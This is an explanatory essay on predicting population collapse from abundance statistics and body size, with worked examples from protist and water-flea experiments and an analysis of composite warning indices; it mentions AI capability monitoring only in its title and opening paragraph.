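# Combining body size with abundance statistics to predict population collapse, and what it suggests for AI early warning

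## Population collapse and the warning signs in abundance counts

A population collapse is a steep fall in the number of individuals of a species in one place, often ending in extinction. To predict collapses in time to act, many ecologists have spent about two decades studying early warning signals, which are statistics that should change in a known direction before a system collapses or shifts to another state. Most of these statistics come from abundance, the number of individuals in the population, which researchers usually estimate by counting a sample at regular intervals. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, added the body size of the individuals and reported that the two measurements together warned more accurately than abundance alone. The idea of combining different kinds of measurement is also relevant to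 monitoring AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

Much of the testing happens in microcosms, small containers such as jars or plastic tubes that hold a few species in a nutrient liquid. The species are usually protists, single-celled organisms with a cell nucleus, and especially ciliates, which swim by beating fine hairs. In 1934 the biologist G. F. Gause used the ciliate *Paramecium* and its predator *Didinium* to connect mathematical models of predators and prey with living populations, and researchers still use the same pair. Altermatt, Fronhofer and colleagues write in *Big answers from small worlds*, a 2015 guide to the method, that protist generations usually last a few hours and that an experimenter can run hundreds of replicates. *Didinium* goes through about twenty generations in ten days, so one person can starve dozens of populations to extinction within weeks and count each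 of them daily. In a mammal that first breeds at the age of five, twenty generations take at least a century, and an ethics committee would not approve deliberately driving dozens of populations extinct.

### Recovery near a tipping point

The simplest model of a population with limited food is the logistic equation:

dn/dt = rn(1 − n/k)

Here n is abundance, r is the growth rate when numbers are low, and k is the carrying capacity, the abundance at which births and deaths balance. The population stands still at n = 0 and at n = k. Suppose a bad day knocks it slightly off k, to n = k + x. Putting this into the equation gives dx/dt = −rx − rx²/k. When x is small the last term hardly matters, which leaves

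x(t) = x(0) exp(−rt)

So the disturbance dies away at the rate r. With r = 1 per day, 37% of it remains after one day. With r = 0.1 per day, 90% remains after one day, and the disturbance takes ten days to fall to 37%.

When conditions worsen, r falls. A worse habitat usually supports fewer individuals too, and the model allows for this if the strength of crowding, b = r/k, stays fixed while r changes. The equation is then dn/dt = rn − bn², and the carrying capacity, r/b, falls to zero along with r. Once r is below zero, deaths exceed births at every abundance and extinction is the only stable state. A tipping point, or bifurcation, is the value of an external condition at which a population's stable state changes. Here it is r = 0, where the stable state changes from persistence to extinction. The population recovers more and more slowly as r approaches this point, which ecologists call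 critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, noted that in various models the slowing starts far from the tipping point and the recovery rate decreases smoothly to zero. The slowing could therefore serve as a warning.

The bifurcation in this model is transcritical, meaning that the persisting state and the extinct state meet and swap stability. Abundance falls continuously to zero, and if conditions improve a little while some individuals remain, the population grows back. In a fold bifurcation, by contrast, the stable state meets an unstable one while the population is still sizeable, both disappear, and abundance drops abruptly to the remaining lower state. This can happen when small populations do badly because they are small (an Allee effect), for instance because individuals no longer find mates. Recovery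 may then require much better conditions than those in which the population collapsed. Slowing down precedes both kinds of bifurcation, so an observer cannot tell from it which one is coming.

### From slow recovery to five statistics

A wild population takes a new knock before it has recovered from the last one, so an observer rarely sees a single disturbance fade. The slowing down has to come out of the fluctuations. Let y be the deviation of abundance from its equilibrium, let Δt be the time between counts, and let one random shock strike in each interval. After an interval the fraction exp(−rΔt) of the old deviation is left, and the new shock comes on top:

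y(next) = a·y(now) + s·ε, with a = exp(−rΔt)

The term ε is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1, and s sets the size of the shocks. This is a first-order autoregressive model, and a is its autoregressive coefficient. To find the variance V of the deviations, take the variance of both sides. The shock is independent of y, and V is the same at both counts, so V = a²V + s², and hence

V = s²/(1 − a²)

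As r approaches zero, a approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. With daily counts (Δt = 1), lowering r from 1 to 0.1 raises a from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance from 1.16 s² to 5.52 s², a nearly fivefold increase, although the shocks have not changed. The size of the increase depends on how the noise arrives. For continuous shocks, *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* (Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves, 2023) gives a variance of h²/2r, where h is the strength of the noise, so the same drop in r raises the variance tenfold.

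Scheffer and colleagues illustrated the effect with a simulated harvested population that collapses at a fold bifurcation. The standard deviation of abundance was higher close to the tipping point than far from it (0.091 versus 0.016), as was the correlation between successive states (0.90 versus 0.76).

Clements and Ozgul took five abundance statistics from this theory. The table gives them for the two growth rates above, where m is mean abundance.

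| Statistic | Computation | r = 1 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by the mean | 1.08 s/m | 2.35 s/m |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Correlation between each value and the one just before it | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Autoregressive coefficient | The a of the model, fitted to the series by least squares | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Return rate | 1/a | 2.72 | 1.11 |
| Density ratio | Strength of slow fluctuations divided by strength of fast ones | 4.3 | 37 |

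The return rate should fall before a collapse and the other four should rise. The density ratio compares the slow fluctuations in a series of counts with the fast ones, because a population that recovers slowly has stronger slow fluctuations than fast ones. The values in the table compare one cycle every twenty days with one every two days, the example frequencies in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012).

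The five statistics provide far fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. Dakos and colleagues describe the lag-1 autocorrelation and the autoregressive coefficient as mathematically equivalent, and the return rate is one divided by the autoregressive coefficient. In the model above, the density ratio also depends only on a. Clements and Ozgul concede that the autocorrelation, the autoregressive coefficient and the return rate are very similar, but keep all three because they have performed differently on noisy data, which is a fair reason for computing them. But when they all rise or fall together as expected, the observer has learned only that a went up, and should not count each statistic as separate confirmation.

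Only the coefficient of variation adds information, because it also depends on the size of the shocks and on the mean. If abundance falls to a tenth of its earlier level while the standard deviation stays the same, the coefficient rises tenfold, whether or not recovery has slowed. It therefore detects a declining population readily, but the counts alone would also show the decline.

### True warnings, false warnings and controls

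A warning is a true positive if a collapse follows it and a false positive if none does. The lead time is the time between the warning and the event it warns of. It depends on which event the researcher chooses, because a population can pass its tipping point well before its last member dies. The theory doesn't predict when the event will happen, since rising autocorrelation shows only that recovery has slowed.

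A warning signal's true and false positive rates both matter, and the false positive rate matters more than one might think. Suppose a signal goes off in 90% of populations that are about to collapse and in 20% of those that are not. If five of every hundred monitored populations are about to collapse, the signal will raise four or five true alarms and nineteen false ones, so a manager who acts on every alarm will be wrong about four times in five.

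The 20% in that example can only come from populations that did not collapse, so a test needs controls, which are populations kept under constant conditions while the others deteriorate. Any warning in a control is a false alarm. Controls are easier to run in a microcosm than outdoors. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter and colleagues (2011) added top predators to a lake over three years to upset its food web, and monitored one adjacent lake as the reference. Many other studies have no controls. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) point out that researchers often choose historical records because they ended in a known collapse. Fluctuations in such records may be large near the end because a large fluctuation helped to cause the collapse, and the rise in variance is then mistaken for slowing down.

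### Why abundance signals disappoint

Even with good controls, the record of these warning signs is mixed, and a signal can be useless even when the mathematics behind it is right. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, found that error rates for common indicators can be severe even under favourable assumptions. The problems come partly from the data and partly from the way populations collapse.

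The most obvious problem with the data is that the series are short. Clements and Ozgul had twenty counts for each population, and an autocorrelation estimated from twenty counts has a standard error of about 0.2 when the true value is 0.37. If r falls from 1 to 0.5, halfway to the tipping point, the true value rises to 0.61, a change of little more than one standard error. Analysts usually compute the statistics in a window that moves along the series, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes advise at least 30 to 50 observations in each window, which few field surveys could supply. Dakos and colleagues simulated 1,000 time steps, with a collapse near step 970, and used windows of 485 points. The autocorrelation rose clearly. The standard deviation also rose, but at the settings they had chosen for their analysis the trend had a P value of 0.073, above the conventional threshold of 0.05, even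 though they had built the series to collapse.

Counting more often helps only if the interval suits the species. If the observer in the worked example had counted every ten days, the value of a would have risen from nearly zero at r = 1 to 0.37 at r = 0.1, and a collapse could easily have happened between two visits.

A starving population also falls in number, and any trend makes neighbouring counts more alike and spreads the values out, which raises the autocorrelation and the variance even without critical slowing down. The standard remedy is to subtract a smoothed curve and analyse what remains. If the curve follows the data too closely, subtracting it removes the fluctuations along with the trend. Dakos and colleagues found that the narrowest smoothing settings sometimes made the standard deviation appear to fall before the collapse.

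Counting error also distorts these warning signs. Suppose a tube holds fifty ciliates in 10 ml and the researcher counts those in 1 ml, roughly the density and sample size of the 2016 experiment. The expected count is five, but chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 2.1, or 42% of the count. At ten ciliates in the tube, the expected count is one and the error is 95%. The coefficient of variation more than doubles from sampling alone, with no change in how the population recovers. Counting error also lowers the measured autocorrelation, because errors on successive days are independent. If the error variance equals the real variance, a true autocorrelation of 0.90 is measured as 0.45, which is what a perfect count would give for a fairly healthy population with r = 0.8. A larger sample would reduce the error, but as Altermatt and colleagues warn, taking more liquid out of a culture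 also disturbs it more.

Better counts do not help when a population collapses without its recovery slowing first. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes separate the gradual approach to a bifurcation from three other routes. Random fluctuations can push a population across the unstable state into decline even though its recovery rate has not fallen. A stress can grow faster than the population can adjust to it. A single event, such as a fire or a heatwave, can also cause the collapse. None of these gives r time to fall gradually towards zero, so none should produce the classic signals. The signals can also run backwards. If worsening conditions narrow the range of abundances from which a population can recover, without weakening the pull back to equilibrium, recovery speeds up, and variance and autocorrelation fall as the collapse approaches. An observer waiting for a rise would mistake this fall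 for a good sign. The review attributes this result to Titus and Watson, who derived it for populations with an Allee effect.

Variance can also give a false alarm. In the formula h²/2r, it rises when r falls or when the noise h gets stronger. Doubling the noise, for instance through more erratic weather, quadruples the variance even in a population that is nowhere near a tipping point. The lag-1 autocorrelation in that model depends on r and not on h, so it would not change, and an analyst who looked at both statistics could notice the mismatch. Dakos and colleagues recommend combining methods partly because it may reduce false alarms. They add that it does not rule out missed collapses. If recovery never slows before a collapse, every statistic that depends on slowing will miss it.

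## What body size shows that a head count does not

The members of a population may look different before it collapses, even if its recovery never slows. A trait signal is a warning based on a measured property of individuals, such as their mean body size or the spread of their sizes. It is a trend in a direction predicted in advance from how the stress affects each individual. Clements and Ozgul expected the mean size of starving ciliates to fall, and thought the standard deviation of their sizes might rise. They note that the theory gives no reason to look for the classic signals, such as rising autocorrelation, in size data.

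The calculation is simpler than for abundance, since the observer only compares the average size in today's sample with earlier averages. But a fall in size should precede a collapse only if the cause of the collapse also makes individuals smaller, whereas slowing down should occur during any gradual approach to a bifurcation, whatever drives it. Clements and Ozgul therefore ask for a theoretical reason to expect a trait to respond before anyone uses it as a warning sign.

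### Why starving cells shrink before their numbers fall

*Didinium* multiplies by splitting in two. With plenty of prey, each daughter cell grows to roughly its parent's size before dividing. With less prey, cells grow less and get smaller. Smaller cells divide less often because they take longer to build up enough material. Cells also keep dying, and in the 2016 cultures the researchers removed a tenth of each population every day as their sample. The number of cells falls once divisions no longer make up for these losses, and by then the average cell may have been shrinking for some time.

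*Effects of irradiance and prey deprivation* describes an experiment on another single-celled organism, the dinoflagellate *Nusuttodinium aeruginosum*. The cells divided about four times in their first fourteen days without prey, and deaths outnumbered divisions only after that. A head count alone would have shown a growing culture for two weeks. But the cells' volume dropped right after the first division, and from day 4 they measured almost half their original length, which means about an eighth of the volume if they kept their shape. The comparison with *Didinium* is loose, because this organism keeps working chloroplasts from its prey and can live partly on light. The experiment does show that cells can shrink before division slows, since these cells kept dividing without growing back in between.

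Body size helps predict a collapse if it affects the growth rate r. Clements and Ozgul describe a population in which larger individuals reproduce more successfully, so r falls as individuals shrink, until the population collapses. Suppose, for illustration, that r falls linearly from 1 per day at full cell width to zero at 60% of that width. When the cells have lost 20% of their width, r has halved. The autocorrelation of twenty daily counts would hardly reveal the drop in r, but the loss of width is much easier to see.

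The spread of sizes may widen because scarcity affects individuals unequally. Suppose captures are random in a tube of 50 *Didinium*. With 300 *Paramecium* a day, there are six for each *Didinium*, and hardly any go without. With 50 a day, 37% of the *Didinium* catch nothing and 26% catch two or more, so some keep growing while others shrink. Clements and Ozgul add that food may be patchy and that larger individuals may outcompete smaller ones, which would both widen the spread further.

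This expectation is weaker than the one for the mean. If every cell shrinks by the same fraction, the standard deviation shrinks by that fraction too, so the spread widens only if the inequality among cells is large enough to outweigh this. The spread also narrows if the smallest cells die first. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes treat a narrowing spread as the warning, arguing that a population of mixed ages and sizes copes better with a variable environment than a uniform one. Anyone who uses the spread has to know which process dominates in the species they are studying, or they could mistake a real warning for good news.

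### Less error and shorter records

Besides responding earlier, size may be easier to estimate than abundance. In the earlier example of a tube with fifty *Didinium*, even a fall in the expected count from five to zero is only 2.4 times the sampling error. If the widths of individual cells vary by 15%, the average width of five cells has an error of about 7%, so a 20% loss of width is three times the error. The number of cells sampled varies by chance from day to day, but this does not bias their average width.

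The advantage disappears if the animals shrink only slightly. A 5% loss of width would be smaller than the error of the mean, and a count might then do better. The sample must also represent all sizes. If small fish escape the net or an observer overlooks small animals, the estimated mean will be too high. A constant bias does little harm to a trend, but the bias may change as the animals shrink. Samples also get smaller as a population becomes rare, and a single cell gives a poor estimate of the mean and no estimate of the spread. Clements and Ozgul say that size is especially useful if its trend is less prone to error than the trend in abundance.

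A strong trend with little noise also takes fewer observations to detect. Arkilanian, Clements and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of time series length and resolution*, shortened the 2016 *Didinium* records one count at a time, always removing the earliest. They measured the strength of a signal with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation with time that equals 1 if the signal rises at every step and 0 if it has no trend. A population with a tau of zero or less counted as a missed collapse. In their simulations, abundance signals needed about ten generations of data when conditions worsened fast and five when they worsened at a moderate pace. In the real cultures, most abundance signals gave no confident forecast even with the full record. Mean size, alone or added to an abundance statistic, gave a positive trend at almost every length. The researchers conclude that signals that include size work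 on records half as long. They put ten generations of Atlantic bluefin tuna at 22 to 35 years, so halving the record would save more than a decade of monitoring.

Arkilanian and colleagues analysed only the starving populations and left out the controls, so they could measure missed collapses but not false alarms. When food declines steadily and the cells shrink with it, a strong trend in size is almost guaranteed. Lengths of time given in generations also need care, because Arkilanian and colleagues took a *Didinium* generation to be about two days, whereas the 2016 paper's figure of twenty generations in ten days implies half a day.

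### Models of when size moves first

Whether size responds before abundance depends on how fast conditions worsen and on the biology of the species. Baruah, Clements and colleagues (2018), in *When do shifts in trait dynamics precede population declines?*, built a model to find out when it does. Each individual has a trait value z, which could be its body size, and the environment determines an optimal value θ. An individual's reproductive success falls off with its distance from the optimum:

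W = exp(−(z − θ)²/2w²)

The larger w is, the less a mismatch reduces fitness. The population starts at the optimum, θ = 2, which then falls to 0.5. The mean trait can follow in two ways. Individuals with better-suited values leave more offspring, who inherit those values. Individuals can also adjust their own bodies in response to an environmental cue, without any genetic change. Biologists call this plasticity.

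The model assumes a closed population, limited by crowding, whose generations do not overlap and whose members all experience the same environment. Plasticity cannot evolve. The model leaves out evolutionary rescue, in which a declining population adapts in time to recover, because the researchers wanted to study only the initial decline.

The simplest case is one generation without plasticity. Let δ be the distance the optimum has moved, and σ² the heritable variance of the trait. The mean trait moves by δσ²/(w² + σ²), and abundance falls by a fraction of about δ²/(2(w² + σ²)). With the model's values, w² = 40 and σ² = 0.5, a jump of 1.5 in the optimum lowers abundance by 2.7% and the mean trait by 0.9%, while a jump of 0.2 lowers them by 0.05% and 0.12%. Abundance depends on the square of δ because reproductive success is nearly flat around the optimum, so a small mismatch barely lowers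 abundance even though selection already moves the trait.

The two percentages are equal when δ = 2σ²/z₀, where z₀ is the starting value of the trait. Here that break-even point is 0.5. More heritable variation raises it, so the trait moves more than abundance over a wider range of jumps. But the break-even point also depends on z₀, and so on the scale of measurement. If the trait had started at 20, with everything else the same, the break-even point would be 0.05, and abundance would move more even after the jump of 0.2. Real measurements have the same problem, since a cell of constant shape that loses 20% of its width loses 49% of its volume.

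To study longer periods, Baruah and colleagues simulated twenty generations after the change began. They summed the proportional changes in the trait and in abundance over that time, then subtracted the abundance sum from the trait sum. A trait counts as having moved "before" abundance if its sum is larger, and early changes count for more because they last longer. The table gives the results. Unless a row varies them, σ² is 0.5, the strength of plasticity is 0.2 and the net reproductive rate is 1.2.

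| Factor | Values in the simulations | Effect on which moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Optimum moves 1.5 units in about 5 to more than 30 generations | Trait first only if the move takes more than about 15 generations |
| Heritable variance | 0.05 to 0.6 | More variance favours the trait, but only under slow change |
| Plasticity | 0.05 to 0.6 | Above 0.2, trait first even under fast change |
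| Net reproductive rate | 1.1 to 1.5 | Under fast change, trait first only above 1.2 |
| Predictability | Cue follows the environment, or stays constant | With a constant cue, abundance falls first even under slow change |

Predictability matters because plasticity depends on a cue, such as the paper's example of the snow cover that ground squirrels use to time their exit from hibernation. If snow cover stops matching the food supply, the squirrels adjust to the wrong thing or not at all, and their numbers fall before their bodies change. The trait's lead over abundance also shrank when the researchers let selection use up the heritable variation. With favourable settings, though, the trait moved before the standard deviation and autocorrelation of abundance did, especially under medium to slow environmental change. This happened in versions of the model with a transcritical bifurcation and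 in versions with a fold bifurcation.

The researchers then applied the same measure to the starving *Didinium*. When food ran out over ten days, abundance fell first in seven of nine populations. Size moved first in seven of nine over fifteen days, and in four of seven over twenty. Baruah and colleagues regard this as qualitative support for the model, in which slow change favoured the trait. The difference between ten and fifteen days fits the model, but four of seven is only slightly more than half. The researchers suggest that under the slowest starvation the cells shrank too little to outweigh the fall in numbers. Across all three speeds, size moved first in 13 of 25 populations, so an observer who did not know how fast the food was declining could not have relied on size to give the earlier warning.

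*Eco-evolutionary processes underlying early warning signals of population declines* (Baruah, Clements and Ozgul, 2019) used a second model to compare the strength of warning signals. Reproductive rate, genetic variation and plasticity changed the strength of both abundance and trait signals, and combining the two types of signal improved prediction. According to Arkilanian and colleagues, trait signals did better than abundance signals in this model when plasticity or the reproductive rate was high.

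In *Effect of habitat quality and phenotypic variation* (2021), Clements, Baruah and Ozgul kept three populations of the ciliate *Askenasia volvox* with different traits in habitats of two qualities, and exposed them to fast warming, slow warming or none. Habitat quality and warming affected the stability of the populations, and the performance of abundance signals, more than trait diversity did. Trait signals generally performed well in all these conditions. This supports body size as a signal under warming as well as under starvation, though it is a laboratory result on a ciliate.

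### When size misleads

In Clements and Ozgul's scenario, shrinking harms the population because small individuals reproduce less. In the Baruah models, a changing trait helps the population by keeping it better suited to its environment. Baruah and colleagues interpret the *Didinium* data the same way. They argue that under medium starvation, the cells shrank in step with the food supply, which kept the population growing until they could shrink no further. Both accounts allow size to change before abundance. But if shrinking helps, some populations will shrink and then persist, and an observer who takes shrinking as a sign of collapse will raise a false alarm. The 2018 model cannot show how often this happens because it leaves out rescue.

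Field data on climate change suggest that body size often changes when a population is not in danger. AZoLifeSciences' *Climate Change Shifts Animal Timing But Fails To Predict Population Survival* (2026), a news report on a study of wild animals, describes little consistent response in body size and shape to warmer or cooler years. Changes in these traits did not reliably predict whether populations would grow or persist. This does not contradict the ciliate experiments, since the animals in the study were not all starving or close to collapse, but it is a reason not to treat every change in size as a sign of danger. A good breeding season, for example, can lower the mean size by adding many young, small animals.

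Hunting and fishing raise a different problem, because taking the largest animals lowers mean size whether or not the population can sustain the losses. A moderate harvest may lower the mean to a new level where it stays, while a heavier one keeps lowering it and also removes the best breeders. The early part of the record may look the same in both cases. Size can still be useful. *Science at Risk* (2025) reports that whale lengths and catch records contained warnings up to 40 years before the global collapse of whale populations. But the lengths come from whales that hunters chose to kill, so a change in what they hunted would also change the average.

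Some stresses, such as a fast poison or a new disease, kill without making anyone smaller. Arkilanian and colleagues expect size signals to fail when the stress does not affect body size, but an observer could then try another trait. Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, found that *Paramecium* in a gradually polluted culture slowed down, then got shorter, and then fell in number. In another kind of collapse, the dangerous trait may have nothing to do with stress. *Using mathematical modeling to ask meaningful biological questions* (2018) describes a simulated population that shares a renewable resource and whose members differ in how much they consume. Heavy consumers gradually replace light ones, and the light ones delay the crash by leaving more for the rest. Total numbers and the resource look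 healthy for a while, but average consumption is already rising. Because this rise causes the collapse, an observer would need to measure consumption rather than body size.

### A gauge of stress or a gauge of resilience

A more basic objection applies even where size works best. In a starvation experiment, the researchers control the food supply, and the cells shrink because they get less food. Mean size may therefore measure only the feeding schedule, not the population's ability to recover. Clements and Ozgul partly accept this, since they describe body size as a cumulative summary of the conditions a population has experienced. In that sense size measures the stress on individuals, while lag-1 autocorrelation is meant to measure resilience, which is how quickly the population recovers from a disturbance.

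For some predictions the difference does not matter. If food keeps declining until the population starves, any measure that tracks food will change before the collapse. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how much food each animal gets, and a sample of body sizes may be the cheapest way to find out.

The difference matters when the stress stops short of the tipping point. Suppose the experimenter cuts the ration until the cells lose 20% of their width, then holds it there. In the example above, r settles at 0.5 per day and the population persists at lower numbers, so the fall in size has set off a false alarm. The 2016 controls received the full ration throughout, so they show how often well-fed populations give false alarms, but not how often hungry but viable ones do. A better test would include populations on a constant reduced ration.

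Body size also lacks the fixed end point that lag-1 autocorrelation has. In theory, the autocorrelation approaches 1 at the tipping point in every species, whatever the stress. To know how small the animals can get before the population collapses, an observer needs earlier collapses of the same species under a similar stress to compare with, and for most threatened animals there are none.

Combining body size with abundance statistics can help to show why animals are shrinking. The autocorrelation of the counts should rise if the animals are starving towards extinction, but not if they are adapting well, since r then stays where it was. With only twenty counts, however, the absence of a rise is weak evidence that a shrinking population is safe.

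## How several signals are added into one warning index

To combine body size and abundance statistics into a single warning, an analyst has to put them on a common scale. The width of a *Didinium* is measured in micrometres, an autocorrelation lies between −1 and 1, and the density ratio in the earlier worked example rose from 4.3 to 37. If these raw numbers were added, the density ratio would far outweigh the autocorrelation. A composite index avoids this by standardising the signals before adding them. For each signal, the analyst subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation, which gives the number of standard deviations between the signal and its normal level. The result depends heavily on which average the analyst uses as the normal level.

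### Two indices for starving water fleas

Clements and Ozgul took their method from an experiment that John Drake and Blaine Griffen published in 2010. Drake and Griffen gradually cut the food of thirty laboratory populations of *Daphnia magna*, a small freshwater crustacean, and kept another thirty under constant conditions as controls. They tracked four statistics: the coefficient of variation, the lag-1 autocorrelation, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution of the counts is) and the spatial autocorrelation (how closely neighbouring parts of the habitat resemble each other).

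Drake and Griffen (2015), in *Data from: Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, report that all four statistics showed signs of the tipping point as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the populations reached it. The controls did not show these patterns. Adding the statistics together into an index improved the predictions further.

Drake and Griffen built two indices. For W1, they standardised each statistic against the control populations, and for W2, against the population's own past. If a warm spell in the laboratory made population sizes fluctuate more in all sixty populations, W1 would hardly change, because the controls would fluctuate more too, but W2 would rise as if a collapse were coming. Young laboratory populations, including the controls, also overshoot and settle before they become stable, so W2 fluctuated more than W1 in the baseline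 period, before the food declined. Drake and Griffen conclude that warnings without reference populations are affected by such transients, and that anyone using them needs reliable data from before the deterioration.

A fisheries manager has no control populations, so they have to use something like W2. Clements and Ozgul had controls but used the W2 approach too, keeping the controls separate to count false alarms. They therefore tested the version of the method that someone could use in the field.

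The 2010 experiment is weaker evidence for that version than its headline result suggests. In *Warning Signals in Ecological Systems*, a page of research notes from 2011, Boettiger points out that the main article uses only ensemble data. Its coefficient of variation measures how much the thirty starving populations differ from one another on each day, whereas a manager has one population and must calculate the statistic from its successive counts. Drake and Griffen did test individual populations in their supplement. By Boettiger's reading, the coefficient of variation detected about two in three of the collapsing populations there, and the other statistics did worse than chance. He finds it odd that Drake and Griffen built an index from statistics that are wrong more often than right.

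Both findings can be true, because thirty populations together can reveal a faint signal that noise hides in each one. Averaging over thirty independent populations divides the noise by √30, or about 5.5, so a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is useless in one population, becomes a difference of 1.6 standard deviations. The ensemble result therefore supports the theory of slowing down, but the results for individual populations are the better guide to what a manager can expect. Boettiger picked one deteriorating population, tried a method of his own on it, and saw no real hope of detecting a warning.

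Boettiger also complains of "countless and utterly arbitrary choices" in analyses of this kind. For the individual populations, Drake and Griffen had sixteen counts between the start of the deterioration and the estimated tipping point. They calculated each statistic in a moving window of eight counts and treated any increase or local maximum as a warning. They tried both raw and detrended data and kept the raw data, which classified the populations better. Boettiger accepts this as a best case but considers it poor statistical practice, because a method chosen for its success on one set of populations will usually do worse on the next.

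Another of his objections is less convincing. He argues that mean abundance should stay constant as r falls in the logistic model, so the falling mean in the experiment contradicts the assumed bifurcation. His argument holds if the carrying capacity stays fixed, but not if it falls along with r, as it usually does in a worsening habitat. The falling mean may also explain why the coefficient of variation was the only statistic that worked on individual populations, since that coefficient tends to rise whenever numbers fall.

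### The running score

Clements and Ozgul calculated each signal every day, and standardised it against its values up to and including that day. If w(t) is the value of a signal on day t, its score is

z(t) = (w(t) − mean of w(1) to w(t)) / (standard deviation of w(1) to w(t))

Mean body size and the return rate should fall before a collapse, so the researchers multiplied these two scores by −1 to make a positive score always point towards collapse. Each day's composite index is the sum of the scores for the signals the analyst has chosen, with equal weights. They compared all 127 possible combinations of seven signals. They set the threshold at either one or two standard deviations (1σ or 2σ) above the index's own running mean, and counted a warning on any day the index exceeded it.

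The method standardises each signal, then standardises their sum. The table shows both steps for an index that contains only mean size, using invented widths over five days.

| Day | Mean width (µm) | Running mean | Running standard deviation | Flipped score | Height of the score above its own running mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60.0 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 62 | 61.0 | 1.41 | −0.71 | – |
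| 3 | 61 | 61.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71σ |
| 4 | 59 | 60.5 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.07σ |
| 5 | 55 | 59.4 | 2.70 | 1.63 | 1.04σ |

On day 5 the width is 4.4 µm below the running mean of 59.4 µm. Dividing by the standard deviation, 2.70 µm, and flipping the sign gives 1.63. A 1σ threshold gives the first warning on day 4, when the cells are 1 µm narrower than on day 1. That change is probably noise, yet the large drop on day 5 passes the same threshold by only 0.63σ. Neither day reaches 2σ.

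No value on day 5 could have passed 2σ, however small the cells had become. The current width is part of the mean and the standard deviation that the analyst compares it with, so an extreme value inflates its own yardstick. The most extreme case is a series in which all earlier values are equal. Put them at 0 and the current value at 1. The mean is then 1/t and the standard deviation 1/√t, and the score is

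(1 − 1/t) / (1/√t) = (t − 1)/√t

Statistics By Jim, a teaching website, gives the same formula for the largest possible standardised value in a sample. The maximum is 1.79 for five observations and 2.04 for six, so no score can pass 2 before the sixth observation. The same limit applies when the analyst compares the index with its own running mean. Since the first score in the table falls on day 2, the index could not have passed 2σ before day 7. The limit hardly matters for a 1σ threshold, which the index can pass with only three values.

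The analyst could leave the current value out of the running statistics. The width on day 5 would then score 4.26 instead of 1.63, which seems to describe such a sharp drop better. But the width of 59 on day 4 would score 2.0, because the first three widths happened to be close together. With so few observations, including the current value hides real changes and leaving it out exaggerates small ones.

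### Why the index needs a calm beginning

Including the current value in the running mean and standard deviation can prevent an index of mean size alone from warning of a steady decline. Suppose the cells lose the same width every day from the first measurement until nothing is left, with no noise. The running mean and standard deviation both follow the decline, so the score rises towards √3 (about 1.73) but never reaches it. It also never rises one standard deviation above its own running mean, so the index gives no warning at either threshold.

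The index works much better after a calm period. If widths stay between 59 and 62 µm for ten days (60, 62, 61, 59, 60, 61, 59, 62, 60, 61) and then fall to the same 55 µm on day 11, the score is 2.56. That is 2.04σ above its running mean, just enough for a warning at 2σ, whereas the drop on day 5 gave no warning at that threshold.

The running score therefore detects a departure from a stable past, so it needs data from before the decline. Clements and Ozgul had such data because they discarded the first days of their cultures as transient and then kept feeding them in full for several days. Many threatened species attract attention only after their numbers have begun to fall. Some will have longer records from museums or catches, but for the rest, monitoring starts too late to provide a stable baseline.

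Long records cause the opposite problem. Clements and Ozgul acknowledge that even a stable population will cross 2σ if it is monitored for long enough. If the daily values of the index were independent and normally distributed, each would have a 2.3% chance of lying more than two standard deviations above the mean. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 37% over twenty days and 90% over a hundred. Successive values of a running index are far from independent, so the true figures are lower, but they still grow with time. Clements and Ozgul suggest a threshold that rises with the length of the series, but did not test one. Under the same assumptions, keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% would take a threshold of about 2.8σ for twenty values and 3.3σ for a hundred.

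How the index is programmed also affects how early it can give a warning. The file *R/w_composite_ews_fn.R* in the EWSmethods package for the statistics language R contains a later version of the calculation, adapted from code for a 2019 paper by Clements and two colleagues. It lets the user weight the signals and set a burn-in, the number of early counts the program uses before it starts to look for warnings. The default is five. Since the sixth value of the index is the first that can pass 2σ, the earliest possible warning then comes at the tenth count, halfway through a record of twenty.

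The code also scores body size differently from the table above. For each day, it takes the mean of all the sizes so far and compares this mean with its earlier values. In the five-day example, this lowers the score on day 5 from 1.63 to 1.43, because four days of normal widths dilute the drop. The code calculates the return rate by dividing one by the standardised score of the autoregressive coefficient instead of by the coefficient itself. When the coefficient is close to its usual level, that score is close to zero, so if the score moves only from 0.1 to −0.1, the return rate changes from 10 to −10. Adding this signal to an index may therefore add mostly noise.

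### When another signal helps

Adding signals can reduce noise in the same way as averaging repeated measurements. Suppose the scores of n signals each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in a calm population, and that before a collapse the mean of each rises to m. The number m is the strength of the signal. Let ρ be the correlation between the random errors of any two signals. The mean of the sum rises by nm. The variance of the sum is n, for the signals themselves, plus ρ for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The distance between calm and collapse, in standard deviations of the sum, is then

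separation = nm / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With three signals of strength 1 and independent errors, the separation is 3/√3 = 1.73. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, it falls to 3/√8.4 = 1.04. The next table gives the share of collapses an index would detect at each separation, assuming normal distributions and a threshold that gives false alarms in 10% of calm populations.

| Signals, each of strength 1 | Separation | Collapses detected |
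|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 39% |
| Three, ρ = 0 | 1.73 | 67% |
| Three, ρ = 0.5 | 1.22 | 48% |
| Three, ρ = 0.9 | 1.04 | 40% |

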